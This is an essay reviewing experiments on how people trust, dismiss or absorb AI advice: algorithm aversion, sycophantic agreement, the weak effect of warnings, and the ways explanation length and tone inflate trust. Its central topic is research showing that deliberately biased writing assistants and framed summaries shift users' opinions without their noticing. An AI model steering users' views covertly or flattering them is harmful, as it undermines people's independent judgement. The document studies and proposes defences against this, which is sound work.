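In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting errors became reluctant to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, a tendency they called algorithm appreciation. The two findings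 are compatible, because watching a program fail may destroy trust people would otherwise have in it.

Studies of AI advice have also produced mixed results. In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated their preference on ten topics from 0 (AI advice) to 100 (human advice), and the average was 62.9. They preferred AI only for technology and software, and preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships. But a general preference may not predict what people choose when they see actual advice. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants chose the AI's ethical advice over human advice 57% of the time.

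People can like advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to charity after talking with a model, talking with a person or getting no advice. Those who talked with a model rated their adviser as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than those who talked with a person did, but donations were about the same in all three groups.

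When researchers put the donation decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. It may have been much less definite in conversation, so the result doesn't prove that participants ignored a clear recommendation. But it does mean that a survey in which people call chatbots trustworthy is weak evidence of how much the voter would change their view.

### Open agreement and disagreement

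Researchers at the University of Michigan gave 482 adults dilemmas that had no right answer. Participants became more confident in their choices when a chatbot agreed with them. Their confidence did not fall significantly when it disagreed, though any drop may have been too small for the study to detect. The dilemmas were also about relations between people, a topic on which people seem least willing to take an AI's advice.

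If people react this way more generally, gaining confidence when a model agrees with them but ignoring its disagreement, they will become overconfident even when the model is impartial. Suppose someone is 50% confident in each of 100 claims, half of which are true, and asks a model that is right 80% of the time about each one. The model will agree with about 50 of the claims. She should become 80% confident in those and 20% confident in the rest. If she instead stays at 50% on the claims the model disagrees with, her average confidence will be 65%, although only half of the claims are true. She would do even worse with a sycophantic model, because it agrees too readily and its disagreement, which she ignores, is better evidence than its agreement.

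People sometimes change their answers when an AI disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They did so in 32.7% of the trials in which the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those in which it agreed.

Whether people listen to an AI system seems to depend partly on whether events have gone as they expected. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments in which people tended to dismiss contradictory AI suggestions when events had gone as expected, often assuming that the AI was malfunctioning. After an unexpected event, they stopped trying to solve the original problem on their own. A voter surprised by news of job losses in a neighbouring region might therefore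 listen more carefully to a model whose view she would have dismissed a week earlier.

A model can also change people's minds by giving arguments. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* reports an experiment in which people had short conversations with GPT-4o about false or unsupported beliefs they held. The researchers told some people they were talking to a human expert, some that it was ChatGPT and others that it was a layperson. People generally became less certain of their beliefs whatever they had been told, except for Republican-aligned beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. This fits the larger experiments on conspiracy theories, in which models changed people's beliefs substantially with both true and false arguments.

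People may also take an AI's disagreement more seriously when it contradicts someone else than when it contradicts them. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes research in which a chatbot played a human doctor who asked an AI system for a second opinion during mental health consultations. The findings suggest that patients had less confidence in the doctor when the AI disagreed. A voter might similarly use the model's 70% to dismiss an economist she already distrusts, but refuse to let it change her own view.

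### Influence that people don't notice

A source can also change people's opinions without openly stating one. Search engines are an older example. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, people read search results that favoured one answer to whether sexual orientation is inborn or chosen. The number who held the favoured view rose from 135 to 159.

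In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026) reports two later experiments by several of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests, and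 could accept one by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

People who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for felons, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. Users' opinions moved towards the assistant's side, but the control group's did not. Most users still called the assistant reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced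 them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

The researchers made those assistants biased on purpose, so the results don't show how much an ordinary model influences people. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) come closer to ordinary use in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of Seattle's 1919 general strike and student protests in 1968, then asked for their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read one of three factually accurate versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers asked the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it liberal or conservative opinions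 to write from.

| Summaries | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The default summaries had a small effect. If you picked one reader of the default summaries and one reader of Wikipedia at random, the first would have the more liberal opinion only about 54% of the time. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect in any group. The comparison also can't show which source was slanted, since Wikipedia has its own framing. Still, people who only wanted to learn some history ended up with slightly different political opinions depending on which summary they read.

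Talking with a model can also affect how people advise others. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with a model and then wrote advice about it. They reused wording and ideas from the model's messages, and their priorities shifted temporarily towards more personal values. The researchers did not find that participants' advice became more alike overall, perhaps because each had a different conversation.

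### Length, tone and apparent confidence

Part of the voter's reaction will depend on how sure the model sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well people can tell from an explanation whether an answer is right in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). They used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all old models now.

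In one study, researchers extracted the probability each model internally assigned to its own answer. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They usually overestimated it. This could partly be because the researchers had chosen unusually hard questions, of which the models got only 50% to 63% right. People accustomed to more accurate answers would expect too much.

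Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to explain by the questions' unfamiliar difficulty. For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, participants rated the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that did not reach the reader. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did no better at judging the answers.

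In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The voter's answer came with several paragraphs on labour demand, so she should expect to feel surer than if the model had written only "probably yes, 70%". That extra confidence has no basis if she can't assess the paragraphs.

People in the multiple-choice experiments could also give their own answers after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. As a defender of preemption would predict, people without relevant knowledge lost accuracy by overruling the model, even though it was often wrong.

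A friendly tone can have an effect similar to length. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people asked a health question of a chatbot that gave false information. They found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

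Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, worry that written reasoning has this effect too, because it makes a model look like a mind worth deferring to. They ran no experiment, but they cite evidence that even an explanation with random content can increase trust. They recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons. That seems to go too far, because without reasons the voter would have no claims to check.

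Readers also differ in how credible they find AI systems. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, and how credible they found it depended mainly on the person. Younger people, those who already used ChatGPT, and those who accepted the scientific consensus rated it higher. Someone who knows the science may be better at recognising a correct answer, but being young or used to a chatbot doesn't make its answers more accurate.

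### Why people resist a verdict and absorb its framing

People hold firm against a chatbot that openly disagrees with them but adopt the slant of one that only helps them write, most likely because a stated opinion gives them something to compare with their own. If a model's answer on the minimum wage contradicts a voter's view, she can notice and look for a reason to reject it. A model's summary of a strike gives no opinion on the minimum wage, but it affects which facts she remembers and how she describes them, and she may later treat the resulting opinion as her own.

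The writing experiments suggest a further reason. People who write an argument may adjust their opinion to fit it, infer their beliefs from what they wrote, or recall that side's points more easily. Dolan reports that the researchers consider all three possible and did not design the experiments to distinguish between them. Any of the three could explain why writing with an assistant changed opinions more than reading its arguments did. But people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions also shifted their opinions, so using its words was not necessary for the effect.

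The experiment with faces found both reactions in the same people. They rejected most of the AI's answers that contradicted their own, but their judgements became more biased after they worked with it. So a model may have influenced the voter even if she turned down its advice.

It is easy to exaggerate the difference between the effects of stated verdicts and unannounced framing. People moved more than a third of the way towards an AI's openly recommended numerical forecast, while ordinary summaries changed opinions by only a tenth of a point. Open disagreement also changes opinions when it comes with arguments. A direct test would give people the same information either as a stated verdict or as unannounced framing, and measure the change on the same scale.

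The AI's answer to the voter contains both kinds of influence. It gives the figure of 70%, and its paragraphs might also call the wage rise "a cost to small employers" or "a raise for low-paid workers". She could discount the figure because it came from a machine and still be swayed by the paragraphs. Or she could move towards 70% and then move further because the paragraphs made job losses easy to imagine, counting the same judgement twice.

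### Which aids help

Warning people is the simplest remedy, but it did not work in two experiments. In the second writing experiment, the researchers told some people beforehand, and others right afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. In the Penn State experiment, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not reduce trust in the chatbot.

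These warnings were general. In the conspiracy experiments, the corrections that lowered belief also addressed specific false claims. Perhaps a reader who knows only that a source is biased can't tell which of her beliefs to revise. If so, a useful warning for the voter would identify what the model had left out, such as a major study that found no job losses.

Checking the chatbot's answers worked better. The Penn State researchers gave some people an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the chatbot's answer, and required others to click it before continuing. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who clicked, and that nearly half of those with a choice clicked. People who choose to check may already be more suspicious. A more serious limitation is that the chatbot's information was always false, so anything that reduced trust looked like an improvement. A good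 aid would also have to preserve trust in true answers.

The best evidence of an aid that reduces both overtrust and undertrust comes from Steyvers and colleagues. In their second experiment, explanations began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal probability. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the phrase happened to match that probability, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases afterwards, so we don't yet know whether a chatbot that always matched its wording to its internal probability would have the same effect.

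The matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. This matters less to the voter, who wants a probability and can respond to a doubtful answer by changing her view only a little. But the method depends on the model's internal probability being accurate, and nobody can check that for her question.

Writing down her own estimate first, as suggested earlier, probably won't prevent the voter from being influenced, since the people in the second writing experiment had recorded their opinions weeks before and still shifted. But those records let the researchers see a change that most participants denied. If she wrote down 50%, heard the model's estimate of 70%, and a week later is at 80% without having learned anything else, the model's paragraphs have probably moved her further than its estimate justifies.
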